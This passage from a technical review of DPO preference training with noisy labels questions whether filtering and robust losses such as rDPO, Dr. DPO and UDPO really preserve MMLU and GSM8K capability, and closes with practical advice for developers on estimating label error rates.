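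| Model and prompts | Users | MMLU: before, DPO, DPO with filter | GSM8K: before, DPO, DPO with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | Two types | 70.4, 71.1, 72.0 | 87.0, 86.5, 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | Smooth | 70.4, 71.3, 71.8 | 87.0, 87.0, 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer3 | Two types | 71.1, 70.8, 72.0 | 87.0, 86.5, 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer3 | Smooth | 71.1, 71.0, 71.4 | 87.0, 87.0, 87.5 |
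| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Two types | 61.7, 62.8, 63.1 | 51.5, 52.0, 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | Smooth | 61.7, 63.4, 62.8 | 51.5, 53.0, 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer3 | Two types | 61.4, 63.1, 62.8 | 53.0, 56.0, 56.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HelpSteer3 | Smooth | 61.4, 62.1, 62.8 | 53.0, 53.0, 56.0 |

Filtering raised both of Qwen2.5-7B's scores every time, by an average of 0.75 points on MMLU and 1.4 on GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score rose twice and fell twice, for an average change of zero. Cai and Li call the improvement consistent, which is true of win rates but not of the Llama task scores.

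Even the Qwen gains may be due to chance. The untrained model scored 70.4% on MMLU in one set of runs and 71.1% in the other, a gap almost as large as the average gain. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions. The standard error at a score of 87% would then be 2.4 points, larger than almost every GSM8K gain.

There was also little damage to repair, because DPO on the unfiltered labels never scored more than half a point below the starting model on either test. When Cai and Li filtered Qwen's smoothly varying users by their true attentiveness, which no developer could observe, MMLU was 71.9% and GSM8K 88.0%, compared with 71.3% and 87.0% without a filter. At these noise rates, even an ideal filter would have too small an effect for tests of this size to detect.

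Ye and colleagues' experiments with weak judges are stronger evidence. In these experiments, losses designed for noisy labels did not stop mathematical accuracy from falling over repeated rounds, and iterative label refinement did better. The judge's mistakes probably followed a pattern, so the result is weak evidence about random label flips, but it is a direct reason not to assume that a robust loss protects capability.

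A remedy could make an alignment tax worse. Random flips limit the margin, and rDPO, Dr. DPO and UDPO remove that limit. In principle, the model could then move further from the reference model and lose more of its other abilities while its win rate rises. Wu and colleagues measured the KL divergence with 0% and 40% of labels flipped and report no extra movement with Dr. DPO. At 40%, the divergence was 8.32 for DPO and 7.96 for Dr. DPO. They did not test mathematics or knowledge, so it remains unclear whether the remedy harms those abilities.

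### What a developer can justify

If a careful check suggests that fewer than about 10% of labels are wrong, plain DPO is a reasonable choice. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, flipping 10% of labels lowered the win rate by about four points, and Cai and Li found no clear loss in task scores at similar rates. RW-DPO or PLC-DPO might recover those four points, but the evidence comes mostly from reward-model judges, and both methods add settings to tune. A strong uniform correction, such as rDPO with a high ε, is hard to justify at this noise level.

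There is a good case for using a robust loss at noise rates of 20 to 40% if the goal is preference quality and the errors look random. rDPO suits developers who can estimate the noise rate fairly well and err on the low side. Dr. DPO and UDPO require less precise knowledge of the rate, though neither is best on every dataset. cDPO has the weakest record against random flips. None of these losses has been shown to preserve mathematics, coding or knowledge. For tasks with checkable answers, it makes more sense to replace the judge with an automatic checker, since Ye and colleagues found that DPO improved mathematics when the comparisons were correct.

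When the label error rate is unknown, developers should first have careful people relabel a random sample. With 200 pairs and 25% disagreement, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 31%, and the relabellers' own mistakes add to the uncertainty. This estimate is too imprecise to set ε exactly but precise enough to distinguish a low rate from a high one. The disagreements also show whether the errors follow a pattern. If the original labels in those pairs mostly favour the longer or more flattering answer, a loss designed for random flips is unsuitable, and the developer should change the instructions, the judge or the pairs.

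The developer can then train plain DPO and one robust alternative from the same SFT model, and compare all three models on full-size benchmarks as well as by win rate. This takes two training runs instead of one, but it measures the effect on capability, which most of the published comparisons leave out.
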